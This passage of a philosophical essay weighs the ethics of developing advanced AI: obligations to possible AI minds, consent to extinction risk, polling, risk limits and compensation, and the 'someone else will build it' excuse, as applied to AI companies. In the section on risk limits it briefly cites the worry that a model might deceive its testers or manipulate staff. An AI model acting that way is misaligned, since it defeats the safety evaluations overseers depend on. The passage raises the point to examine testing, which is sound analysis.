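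Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, argues that earlier attempts to explain the procreation asymmetry failed because they assumed that well-being is something to promote, so that more of it is always better. The post *Against conditional beneficence* says that many people consider this paper the best defence of the asymmetry, but argues that it rests on conceptual errors. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, also criticise his account, but find it more plausible than earlier ones.

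The lack of an agreed explanation for the asymmetry is a weakness, but rejecting the asymmetry also has an implication that is hard to accept. A couple who could raise a fifth happy child would have a duty to do so, even if other considerations could outweigh it.

Theron Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, thinks the happiness in a possible life can justify creating that life but can't make creating it a duty. This explains why it's permissible to have children even though every life contains some suffering. It would also allow a developer to create a happy artificial mind without making it wrong to refuse.

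The asymmetry doesn't defeat Shiller's argument, because he compares two possible sets of successors. Someone can deny that we must have successors and still think that, if we have them, we should choose the ones who would have better lives. Pummer agrees that we can have a duty of this sort. A critic of replacement would do better to point to the people alive today who want human descendants.

### Minds that might suffer

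The other half of the asymmetry is a reason not to create conscious AI. Sander Beckers argues in *AAAI* that anyone who believes AI could be both superintelligent and conscious should campaign for a ban on conscious AI. If an AI's intelligence could far exceed ours, he sees no reason why its capacity for suffering couldn't as well, a possibility he calls supersuffering.

Copying and speed would make an artificial mind's suffering worse. Beckers borrows a scenario from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which visitors to an attraction electrocute a conscious hologram of a murderer and take home a keychain with a copy that feels the execution forever. Suffering could also happen by accident. If an AI's mind ran a million times faster than ours, a fault that lasted an hour might feel to it like more than a century of pain, and its developers might not notice.

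One objection is that human children might suffer terribly too. Beckers answers that the only sure way to prevent this is for everyone to stop having children, which would end humanity, whereas we can certainly prevent AI suffering by never creating a conscious AI. An AI might instead feel extraordinary pleasure, but he says that preventing suffering is more urgent than creating pleasure.

Beckers is right about the difference between children and AI, but that difference doesn't settle the matter. He relies on supersuffering being possible but doesn't estimate how likely it is. If it were very unlikely and a conscious AI could save millions of lives, being able to avoid the risk might not be a decisive reason to do so.

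A ban on conscious AI would permit advanced AI that felt nothing. But nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines, so a cautious ban might have to cover many systems that aren't conscious.

In *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?* (2023), Sherri Conklin grants that on some utilitarian views we might have a pro tanto duty to create AI superbeneficiaries, even if this required great sacrifices from us. A superbeneficiary is a being whose interests outweigh a human's in quality or quantity. An AI might qualify because it feels more intense pleasure or experiences more in the same time, and a population of AIs might qualify because of its size.

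But she argues that a stronger duty forbids it. She models her argument on the anti-natalist one that people should have fewer children for now, because climate change threatens humanity's survival. Superbeneficiaries would need rare metals and a great deal of energy. Making more of them would endanger both them and us by polluting the environment and using up the materials they need to survive.

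Conklin's argument against creating AIs depends heavily on present technology. Cleaner energy and better recycling would weaken it, and scarce metals are a reason to create fewer AIs rather than none. Conklin accepts that the duty not to create them may be temporary, so her argument supports waiting much better than it supports a permanent ban.

### Why nobody has a claim to exist

In *Our moral obligation toward future sentient AIs?*, a blog post about a 2024 AI summit, David Wood (2024) says he suggested that developers avoid giving powerful AI a will of its own or fully general reasoning. One objection he heard was that this would wrongly deny AIs sentience.

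Wood thinks this objection relies on a misleading inference. Keeping a sentient AI as a slave would be wrong, but it doesn't follow that leaving a non-sentient AI as it is would also be wrong. He concludes that we have no obligation to bring unconceived beings into existence. A utilitarian could still defend such an obligation by appealing to total happiness, but it would be a duty of beneficence rather than a moral debt, because the argument doesn't suppose that possible AIs have any claim on us.

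A debt needs a creditor, and before anyone creates an artificial mind, there is none. If nobody ever creates it, no creditor goes unpaid. If somebody does create it, it already has the existence that the debt was supposed to be for. There is never a moment at which it could demand payment, and the same is true of the people who might one day live around distant stars. Like the dead, none of them would experience the wait. (The cosmic host may already exist, but we haven't wronged it, and we have probably taken nothing from it unless it created us.)

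We can wrong people who don't exist yet. If a company buries toxic waste that poisons a village 50 years later, it will owe something to the villagers, including those not yet born. Parents must care for the children they have, but they owe nothing to the ones they decided not to have. Similarly, a company that creates a conscious AI and leaves it in pain owes that AI relief.

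## Whether anyone may impose the risk on everyone else

The heart patient in Bostrom's surgery analogy can weigh the odds and refuse the operation, and a surgeon who operated anyway would wrong her even if it saved her life. Nobody has asked the world's eight billion people whether they accept the risk from superintelligence, so launching it might be wrong even if it would lengthen people's lives on average.

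### Häggström's taxi

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a canal bridge ahead begins to lift. You would refuse if the driver offered to save five minutes by jumping the gap, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release the model GPT-5. Häggström sees three differences: nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a new model causes a catastrophe, far more is at stake on both sides, and Altman, unlike the driver, has asked almost nobody for permission. He thinks all three make Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's.

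The point about the stakes is doubtful. For someone with 40 years left, a 1% chance of death reduces life expectancy by about five months, which is far too much to give up for five minutes. Advanced AI might offer centuries of life in return, so its defenders can say they are offering a much better trade.

To see whether consent matters by itself, we need a gamble that is good for the passengers but that they refuse. Suppose all three have eaten poisonous mushrooms and the only antidote is across the canal. If they understand that jumping would improve their odds and still tell the driver to stop, it seems he should stop.

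But it can't always be wrong to impose a risk on people without asking them. Decker points out in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that anyone who drives to work might run somebody over, and anyone who talks to a neighbour might give them the flu. Häggström agrees that some risks are too small to matter, and says he wouldn't object to a manoeuvre with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of killing him.

Decker's examples also mostly involve people who impose risks on each other. Pedestrians are often drivers too, and everyone spreads germs. But a farmer in Malawi imposes no risk on AI developers comparable to the one they may be imposing on him.

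### Four kinds of consent

In medicine, each patient can refuse treatment. If everyone on Earth had the same right over superintelligence, a single refusal would stop its development, and even if only one person in a million refused, there would be 8,000 refusals. Häggström discusses an argument by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that anything less than a veto shouldn't count as informed consent, because it leaves people unable to opt out. But universal vetoes would prohibit most other large projects, including many that have made people richer. Häggström concludes that the medical standard doesn't suit decisions about superintelligence.

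Häggström asks for democratic consent, with well-informed voters and elections in which AI risk is a central issue. In a later post, he says that consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" is a reasonable minimum, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

If two-thirds of humanity agreed, this standard would permit a launch, and the other 2.7 billion people would face the danger anyway. Majorities may impose many things on minorities, such as taxes, but they may not take their kidneys. A one-in-a-million chance of death seems closer to a tax, while a one-in-ten chance is much worse than losing a kidney.

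Under representative consent, governments could permit a launch through a treaty or national laws, much as they now decide whether to build nuclear reactors. This is more practical than a world referendum, but the US Congress can't consent on behalf of Nigerians, and many governments don't answer to voters. No legislature appears to have voted to accept a risk of extinction from AI, so developers don't have this kind of consent either.

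Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if they were informed and rational. Bostrom notes that people's stated preferences may not match their interests, for instance because they misjudge how dangerous AI is or what life after it would be like. Someone could use this to argue that a launch is permissible whenever it would benefit people, whatever they say. Häggström calls that a kind of paternalism. He rejects paternalism that would accept a 95% risk of killing everyone for the chance of longer lives, though he doesn't reject all paternalism.

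Hypothetical consent may be enough to treat an unconscious patient, but if she is awake and refuses, it doesn't matter that a more rational version of her would have agreed. Even perfectly prudent people would not all agree to the same AI launch, because the old would accept much higher risks than the young. Hypothetical consent is therefore a poor substitute for asking people, and developers could easily abuse it, since they would be the ones estimating what everyone else would want.

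### What people say they want

Surveys are some evidence of whether a majority would agree, though answering a survey isn't the same as consenting. In October 2025, public figures including five Nobel laureates called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, released a poll alongside it.

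Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the results of that poll, an online survey of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October. The survey described superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks. 30% of respondents said nobody should ever develop it, and 34% said developers should do so only after confirming that they could control it and make it safe. Only 16% wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

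Most respondents (58%) thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. When asked who should decide whether and how to develop it, they most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Leaving the decision to such bodies is closer to representative consent than to a referendum.

Answers also depend heavily on the alternatives offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, reports a June 2026 poll that asked 1,007 likely US voters to choose between policies. They preferred a ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The ban would have lasted only until research proved such systems safe, so it was in effect a pause. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies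 should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. That was an agree-or-disagree question, a format that tends to produce more agreement than a choice between policies.

More recent polls mostly ask about AI in general:

- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 US adults in September. Very few wanted to stop AI completely. They preferred to slow it down, although most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China.
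- Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers an AP-NORC poll published in October. Asked about the speed of AI development, 64% of Americans said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".
- The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI.

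These surveys cover only Americans, who make up about 4% of the people whose consent Häggström wants. People in countries with worse healthcare might be keener on superintelligence, or they might trust American companies less. The results also don't show what chance of extinction people would accept in exchange for a cure for ageing.

Still, it would be hard to read these survey results as majority consent to building superintelligence before anyone has shown that it is safe. The results also suggest that many Americans could come to accept it if someone showed that it was safe, since fewer than a third want a permanent ban.

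### Whether a refusal kills people too

The best reply to the demand for consent is that, as Bostrom stresses, people go on dying while the world waits to develop advanced AI. A dying woman might gladly accept the gamble, and if others block it, she loses her only chance without having consented to that. It isn't obvious why their refusal should count for more than her acceptance.

One argument against imposing the risk is that killing people is usually worse than letting them die. Suppose 1,000 people in a valley have a fatal disease. They can save themselves by releasing a cure into the air, but it has a 5% chance of killing all 1,000 healthy people in the next valley, who have refused to take the risk. Releasing the cure would save 1,000 people and kill 50 on average. It still seems wrong to release it, because the sick might kill their neighbours to save themselves, whereas if they hold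 back, they will die of the disease.

The philosopher James Rachels doubted that this distinction matters in itself. He compared a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance with a man who plans to do the same, finds the boy already drowning and watches him die. The second man seems just as bad as the first. But he could have saved the boy at no risk to himself, whereas the healthy valley can save the sick only by accepting a 1-in-20 chance of death. We don't normally require people to take such a risk for strangers.

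Superintelligence differs from this cure because the people who refuse it are also going to die and might benefit from it. To reflect this, suppose the second valley has the same disease at an earlier stage, and the cure would improve its people's chances on average. Their refusal looks unwise, but doctors may not force treatment on competent patients just because they choose unwisely. But a patient who refuses surgery usually risks only her own life, while the second valley's refusal would also condemn everyone in the first valley to die. The case for a veto is much weaker here, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it succeeds.

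The size of the risk matters too. If the cure had a one-in-a-million chance of killing the second valley, the sick would probably be justified in releasing it despite the refusal. The distinction between killing and letting die therefore seems to support a strict limit on the risk rather than an absolute veto for everyone.

A 5% risk looks well above any such limit when the people in danger are all of humanity. If 30% of people refused, a launch at that risk would kill about 120 million of them on average, roughly as many people as die worldwide in two years. A refusal also doesn't have to be permanent. If the second valley would accept a 0.1% risk, the sick should try to make the cure safer, though some of them may die before they succeed.

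### Risk limits in other industries

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk from AI that a person would accept. Häggström reports that Aaronson would accept 2%. Aaronson thinks this risk is worth taking because AI might save us from other threats. Häggström doesn't give a figure of his own, but he notes that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He is wary of relying on that calculation alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to strange conclusions.

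He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

Some developers have given much higher figures. In 2023, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%, though that might not kill everyone. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, said in 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was perhaps 10 or 20%.

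Regulators in other industries allow far less risk. British safety regulators, in guidance first developed for nuclear power stations, treat a 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death as the most that an industry should normally impose on any member of the public. A 10% chance of death spread over ten years is about 1% a year, or 100 times that limit. American and European aviation regulators want any single kind of failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. At that rate, a plane would have to fly continuously for roughly 12,000 years to reach a 10% chance of such a failure.

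The comparison is imperfect because aviation engineers can draw on decades of crashes and component tests, whereas Amodei and Musk were giving rough personal estimates. Regulators also tolerate high risks when the benefits justify them. A cancer patient may take an experimental drug that would never be acceptable as a headache pill, but the patient agrees to take it. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones with similar benefits. Later researchers disputed his figure, but the general pattern is familiar, since many people who climb mountains for fun would object to a dangerous factory next door.

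Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a system, and he thinks their present tests can't show this. A model might deceive its testers, and no finite set of tests covers every situation it will meet. Testing also requires giving staff access to the model, and a sufficiently persuasive one might manipulate them. These are good reasons to distrust a claim that the risk is one in a million, though they don't show that it is 10%. Still, a regulator wouldn't license a nuclear reactor just because nobody could prove that it was dangerous.

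### Paying people for the risk

Perhaps developers could make the risk fairer by sharing the benefits. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would bear some of the risk from superintelligence, so they argue that fairness requires giving her a matching share of the benefits if it goes well.

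They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for risks that others impose on them, whether or not the harm occurs. This is especially important when the victims could not be compensated afterwards, for instance because they would be dead. They caution that charging innovators for the risks they create, without also rewarding them for the wider benefits, might discourage useful work.

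Sharing the wealth could be cheap if superintelligence made the world rich enough. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy in which 5% of output would give everyone $40,000 a year and excellent healthcare. For eight billion people, the income alone would cost about $320 trillion a year, so the economy would have to be more than 50 times its present size. In a world that rich, even a government that cared only slightly about foreigners could help them a great deal.

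Paying people for the risk before the launch would be much harder. At the American figure of $10 million per life, a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $10 per person, or $80 billion for the whole world, which the world could afford. A 10% risk is worth $1 million per person, or $8,000 trillion, which is more than 60 years of world output. Officials could reduce the bill by using lower values for people in poor countries, but paying them less than Americans for the same chance of being killed would seem unjust.

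Developers would therefore have to pay most of the compensation after the launch, and only if it went well. The girl would need a guarantee that they couldn't back out once they were rich and no longer needed anyone's cooperation, and a company's promise probably wouldn't be enough.

Even full payment doesn't replace consent. If someone takes a neighbour's car without asking and leaves a generous sum on her doorstep, she still hasn't agreed to it. But a binding share of the benefits would make the outcome fairer. It might also help win a majority, because it would give people in countries without AI companies a much better reason to agree.

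## The claim that if we do not build it, someone else will

A developer might admit that nobody has consented to the risk and still say that refusing to build would be pointless, because a rival would impose the same risk a few months later. This argument relies on replaceability, the degree to which others would do the same thing if a given actor did not. People use it to reach two different conclusions. One is an excuse:

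1. If I don't build advanced AI, someone else will, at about the same time and with about the same risk.
2. An act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse.
3. So it isn't wrong for me to build it.

The other is a positive case for taking part:

1. If I don't build it, someone less careful will.
2. My taking part would make the outcome better.
3. So I should take part.

The claim that someone else would build advanced AI anyway works best as an excuse if a company is just like the one that would replace it, but the positive case for building requires the company to be different. To make both arguments, a company has to say that others would do all the harm it does but not the good, which is possible but convenient for the company. The excuse also shows only that building is permissible, not that it is a duty.

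### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known example comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams and appears in the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*. George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health and can't find work, and the strain on his family is hurting his small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George objects to such weapons, but if he refuses the job, a keener chemist will take it.

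A utilitarian would probably tell George to accept, since his family would benefit and the research would go more slowly. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Williams argues that this is the wrong answer. He says that asking George to drop his deepest convictions whenever they conflict with the utilitarian calculation is "an attack on his integrity".

Williams is less sure about his other example, in which soldiers will shoot 20 captives unless a traveller named Jim shoots one of them himself. He thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot. One difference is that Jim knows his act would save 19 people, whereas George can only hope to slow a research programme a little. Someone who joins an AI company to make it safer is usually in George's position.

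Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, is less sympathetic to people who refuse. He discusses what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover objects that a person who follows it may avoid doing wrong himself while other people suffer the consequences. We can admire his character and still think he made the wrong decision.

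Glover seems right about this when the stakes are as high as they may be with AI. If taking a job would make human extinction less likely, a researcher's discomfort is a weak reason to turn it down. But it is much harder to tell whether taking the job would have that effect.

### What a refusal can change

Glover points out that the excuse would cover almost any crime, because someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer. But as a consequentialist, he accepts that only outcomes matter, so he attacks the first premise instead. He argues that "someone else will do it" rarely shows that the total consequences would be the same.

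A scientist who turns down weapons work can look for a more useful project, one that the person who takes the job might never have done. If he refuses on principle, he makes the work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he instead took the job and worked as slowly as possible, he would have to deceive his employer for years, and Glover doubts that people can confine that much dishonesty to one part of their lives. *George the Chemist* (Talanker, 2021) treats George's problem as partly about sabotage and duplicity, since his colleague advises him to hide his views to get the job.

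Glover calls effects that build on themselves "spirals". When people sell a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too. Similarly, if a respected researcher left an AI company, her colleagues might start to have doubts about their own jobs, and the company might find it harder to recruit. Nobody can say in advance how many departures it would take to start a spiral, and most departures probably don't start one.

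Glover accepts that these effects won't always favour refusing. An unknown scientist has little influence on others, so if he has a large family and no other offers, he may do more good by taking the job.

People often reply to this excuse by asking what would happen if everyone reasoned that way. Glover doesn't find this very helpful. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that we have to describe George's act fully, as taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take. If everyone in exactly that position accepted, the outcome would be no worse than if they all refused. Ignoring what others will do can also be dangerous, as when a country disarms alone and its enemies destroy it.

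### Small shares of a large harm

A related excuse is that one engineer's contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers it with a story about 100 bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. Each decides he has harmed nobody, because no villager could notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, and he calls this the principle of divisibility.

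Derek Parfit made a similar point in *Reasons and Persons* with an example of 1,000 torturers. Each presses a button that increases the pain of each of 1,000 victims by an amount too small to feel, and together they cause agony.

Suppose that 1,000 engineers together raise the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point. In a world of eight billion people, that is 80 million expected deaths, or 80,000 for each engineer, so even a small share of the responsibility can be very large. This doesn't show that the work is wrong, because the engineers can also claim equal shares of any lives it saves.

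Divisibility doesn't defeat the argument from replaceability, though. If another bandit would have replaced anyone who stayed at home, one bandit's absence would not have saved any beans.

In another of Parfit's cases, two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman made a difference to whether the man died, but it would be absurd to say that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. If he is right, two AI companies can't both excuse building advanced AI by saying that the other would build it anyway.

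The essay *The Ethics of Building What We Cannot Control* makes the same point about AI more bluntly, arguing that "strategic pressure does not confer moral permission" and that everyone who takes part bears some of the responsibility. This is a good answer to the excuse that someone else will build it anyway. It doesn't refute the positive case for taking part, because someone who joins the gunmen to spoil their aim is not in the same moral position as the others.

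### How AI companies use the argument

AI companies have mostly relied on the positive case. In 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI later that year. In 2021, several former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, partly to put more emphasis on safety.

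Anthropic gives its version of this argument in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave. Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it would be better for developers focused on safety to be at the frontier than to leave it to others.

Anthropic also says that a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably develop advanced AI more cautiously and with less commercial pressure. It still takes "full responsibility" for its actions, and apologises to Claude for any unnecessary harm it is causing, in case Claude can be wronged. It therefore doesn't excuse itself by saying that someone else would build advanced AI. But taking responsibility doesn't make developing it a good bet, and the rest of the world shares the risk.

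The bet also differs from George's choice in two ways. First, George would keep the keener chemist out by taking the job, since only one chemist can hold it, but a new AI company doesn't take anyone's place. OpenAI and Google carried on after Anthropic was founded. Second, although Anthropic may have drawn some staff, customers and investors away from them, it also gave them another competitor and so another reason to hurry.

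The other difference is that George would help by being slower than his replacement, whereas Anthropic has to keep up with its rivals. Anthropic says commercial success is central to its mission because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. So Anthropic has to be more careful than its rivals, and its influence also has to outweigh the effect of the competition it adds.

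The history of these companies is a reason for doubt. Altman wanted an alternative to Google, Anthropic's founders wanted an alternative to OpenAI, and Musk later founded xAI as another. Each may have been sincere, and some may have been right about their rivals, but the result was several companies racing each other rather than a single careful one.

An individual researcher's choice is closer to George's, since a job at an existing company may go to someone else if the researcher declines it. The cases still differ, because a company short of talented people might hire both candidates.

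### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy, mostly studying the risks from AI, before he joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he makes much of the case against the company himself. He thinks the technology it is building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He also thinks that even people who care only about themselves would probably be better off if superintelligence came at least a few years later.

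He concludes that the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the risk, and that the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence rest on the possibility that someone else will. He warns that some versions of this argument are bad, such as saying that others will build it anyway and "I want to be part of the action".

Carlsmith still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A company at the frontier can do safety research on the most capable models and publish the results, give the public credible evidence of danger, and support regulation. He feels worse about today's AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He acknowledges a weakness in this thought experiment, since it requires imagining what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some of them might be working in governments or non-profits, or making other AI companies safer.

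Carlsmith is also wary of assuming that Anthropic will do the right thing when doing so would cripple its business. This is a serious problem for the positive case, because the most valuable thing a careful company could do might be to drop out at the right moment. He thinks such a moment could come, and wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would recognise it and act.

He doesn't think Anthropic should shut down now to set an example. Some developers appear willing to continue whatever anyone else does, so he doubts they would follow it. He also thinks it could be right for a particular person to work at Anthropic even if the company were harmful overall, provided their work there did enough good.

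The essay covers several ways in which safety researchers who join AI companies might do harm:

- They might lend the company more trust than it deserves.
- They might speak less freely in public.
- Their colleagues and their salaries might change their views.
- Anthropic already employs so many of them that other institutions may go short.

Carlsmith negotiated the right to publish his own views without the company's approval, except on his work there, and says he will try to stay financially comfortable with leaving. One reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on the forum LessWrong asked why he would accept shares in the company, since he could lose a lot of money by concluding that a model was unsafe. Company leaders face the same problem, and money isn't the only temptation. Haggstrom suspects that glory and ambition motivate Amodei more than profit does. When people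 with these incentives judge that their own company is safer than the alternatives, we should ask for evidence from outside it.

Another commenter complained that Carlsmith had ignored an obvious option, working for a treaty that would restrain Anthropic and all its rivals. Carlsmith does argue that people inside companies can promote restraint too, and he says he considered other jobs, though he doesn't describe that comparison. But the commenter has identified a gap in the usual argument, which considers only whether George or his replacement works in the laboratory and overlooks that George could spend his career trying to get it closed.

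A company that builds dangerous technology only because others would build it anyway should also want to stop the others. Carlsmith accepts this, and says Anthropic should be ready to support and join the right sort of effort to ensure that no one builds superintelligence until we know far more about how to do so safely. A company that made the argument while lobbying against every such effort would be insincere.

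### An exit that costs 30 days

Suppose that one developer's exit would delay advanced AI by 30 days, because rivals would do nearly all of its work. About 170,000 people die each day worldwide, so if AI would have prevented every death in that time, the delay would result in about 5.1 million deaths. If AI would have prevented none of them, the delay would result in no additional deaths and allow 30 more days for safety work.

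If the probability of catastrophe is 20%, the launch has an 80% chance of going well, and the 30-day delay would lead to about 4.1 million expected deaths. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, as in an earlier example, 30 days of it would lower the risk by about 0.16 percentage points and prevent about 13 million expected deaths. The exit therefore looks like the better choice by about nine million expected lives.

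However, this assumes that the remaining developers are just as careful. Let e be the number of percentage points by which the catastrophe probability rises because the careful developer has gone. Each point is worth 80 million expected deaths, so, in millions, leaving is better only if

13 − 80e > 4.1

which means that e must be below about 0.11. If the developer's presence reduces the catastrophe probability by more than that, or roughly 1 in 900, it should stay.

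Nobody can measure an effect that small. If the company's presence pushes its rivals to cut corners, e is negative and the case for leaving is stronger. The result also depends heavily on how fast safety work reduces the risk. If it reduces the risk by only 1% of its value each year, 30 days would prevent only about 1.3 million expected deaths, and leaving would be worse than staying even if the rivals were equally careful. The extra month helps only if people use it for safety work, which the developer's former staff could do.

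### What remains of a duty to build

If others will build advanced AI anyway, I don't have to help build it. The cures would come without me, just as a drowning child doesn't need another rescuer when three strong swimmers are already on their way. Someone else would also meet any obligation that only AI can fulfill, as a friend might pay a tenant's overdue rent.

An engineer who is completely replaceable can't claim that she must stay at an AI company for the sake of people who are dying, because someone else would do the same work if she left. Her replaceability is as good an excuse for leaving as for building, and the effects Glover describes may make leaving the better choice.

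She could still have a duty if she would make advanced AI arrive sooner or make it safer, though these aims often conflict, as in the 30-day example.

A duty to make AI safer requires a researcher to help build it only if she can't do the safety work elsewhere. Sometimes she can't, because outside researchers can't fully study the strongest models unless a company gives them access. But companies could give access to more outside researchers.

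## Whether advanced AI is inevitable

An engineer can be completely replaceable even if advanced AI is not inevitable, because her replacement also has to choose to do the work. People who call advanced AI inevitable could mean any of three things:

1. Someone will build it eventually, unless science and technology more or less stop.
2. Someone will build it soon, whatever any one company or country does.
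3. Someone will build it soon, whatever everyone does.

Only the last claim would make a collective halt pointless, but the evidence people give for it usually supports one of the others.

### Sooner or later

The best-known argument that someone will eventually build advanced AI is the technological completion conjecture, which Bostrom put forward in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Neglected technologies become easier to build as general knowledge and instruments improve, until a tiny effort is enough. Development would stop if civilisation collapsed or if the world decided to give up research.

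Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be possible but too difficult ever to develop, or people might never develop something they could have, even though they went on developing other things. A permanent and effective ban on advanced AI would be an example of the second, so it would be circular to assume the conjecture in order to prove that a ban must fail. But Bostrom's reasoning does show that a ban will get harder to enforce if chips and software keep improving for other purposes.

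The conjecture also gives no date, so advanced AI in 2030 and advanced AI in 2330 would both fit it. Bostrom points out that we may have no idea where a traveller will be after one hour but know that she will have arrived after five. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspects that people treat a temporary delay as no delay at all.

Delaying a technology can matter a great deal, because its danger depends partly on what people have developed before it. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) gives the example of a missile shield, which is worth much more if it exists before many countries have long-range missiles. Likewise, advanced AI would be safer if reliable methods of controlling it came first.

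### From one actor to everyone

Suppose five companies are trying to build advanced AI within ten years, nobody else can, and each has an independent 60% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. If one company drops out, the chance is still about 97%, so each can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would barely matter. But the chance falls to 60% if four drop out, and to zero if all five do.

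To show that advanced AI will arrive soon no matter what people do, we would need evidence about what development could continue despite a serious worldwide attempt to stop it. Secret government projects and small groups with cheap equipment are the most likely to continue.

### The case for expecting it soon

The possible rewards of advanced AI are enormous, and investors are already spending heavily. At one of the six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 analysed in Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell estimated that AI with general human-level abilities would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, more than a century of world output. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), the four companies planned to increase their capital spending, much of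 which pays for AI data centres, by 77% in a year.

Many organisations can also build strong models, and some release them openly, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (2025) estimates how long open models take to match the best closed ones. There was still a clear gap in September 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's leading open model scored 46.3 on an index of AI ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis's page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* (2026) gives that closed model a score of 58, though the gap of about 12 points can't be converted precisely into months.

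The cost of training AI is also falling. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, performance that takes $1 billion of computing power to reach today would take about $5.5 million in five years, even if chips got no cheaper.

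William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" because the algorithms are public and software can travel anywhere.

These are good reasons to think no single company can prevent advanced AI, but weaker evidence that everyone together couldn't. Dally's genie refers to the AI that already exists. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can prevent the spread of something people already know how to make. The strongest open models come from large companies such as Xiaomi, which a collective halt would include. A halt would also stop much of the research that makes training cheaper, though probably not all of it.

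Others argue from the long history of technology. The inventor Ray Kurzweil says that each technology's growth eventually levels off, but a new one takes over, so overall progress remains exponential. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, reply that anyone who calls advanced AI inevitable on these grounds has to be certain that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history will keep following the same pattern, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. They also cite evidence that research productivity has been halving roughly every 13 years.

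AI has improved quickly, which makes an early arrival of advanced AI more plausible. But this trend will continue only if people keep spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it.

### Who decides, and what people have declined

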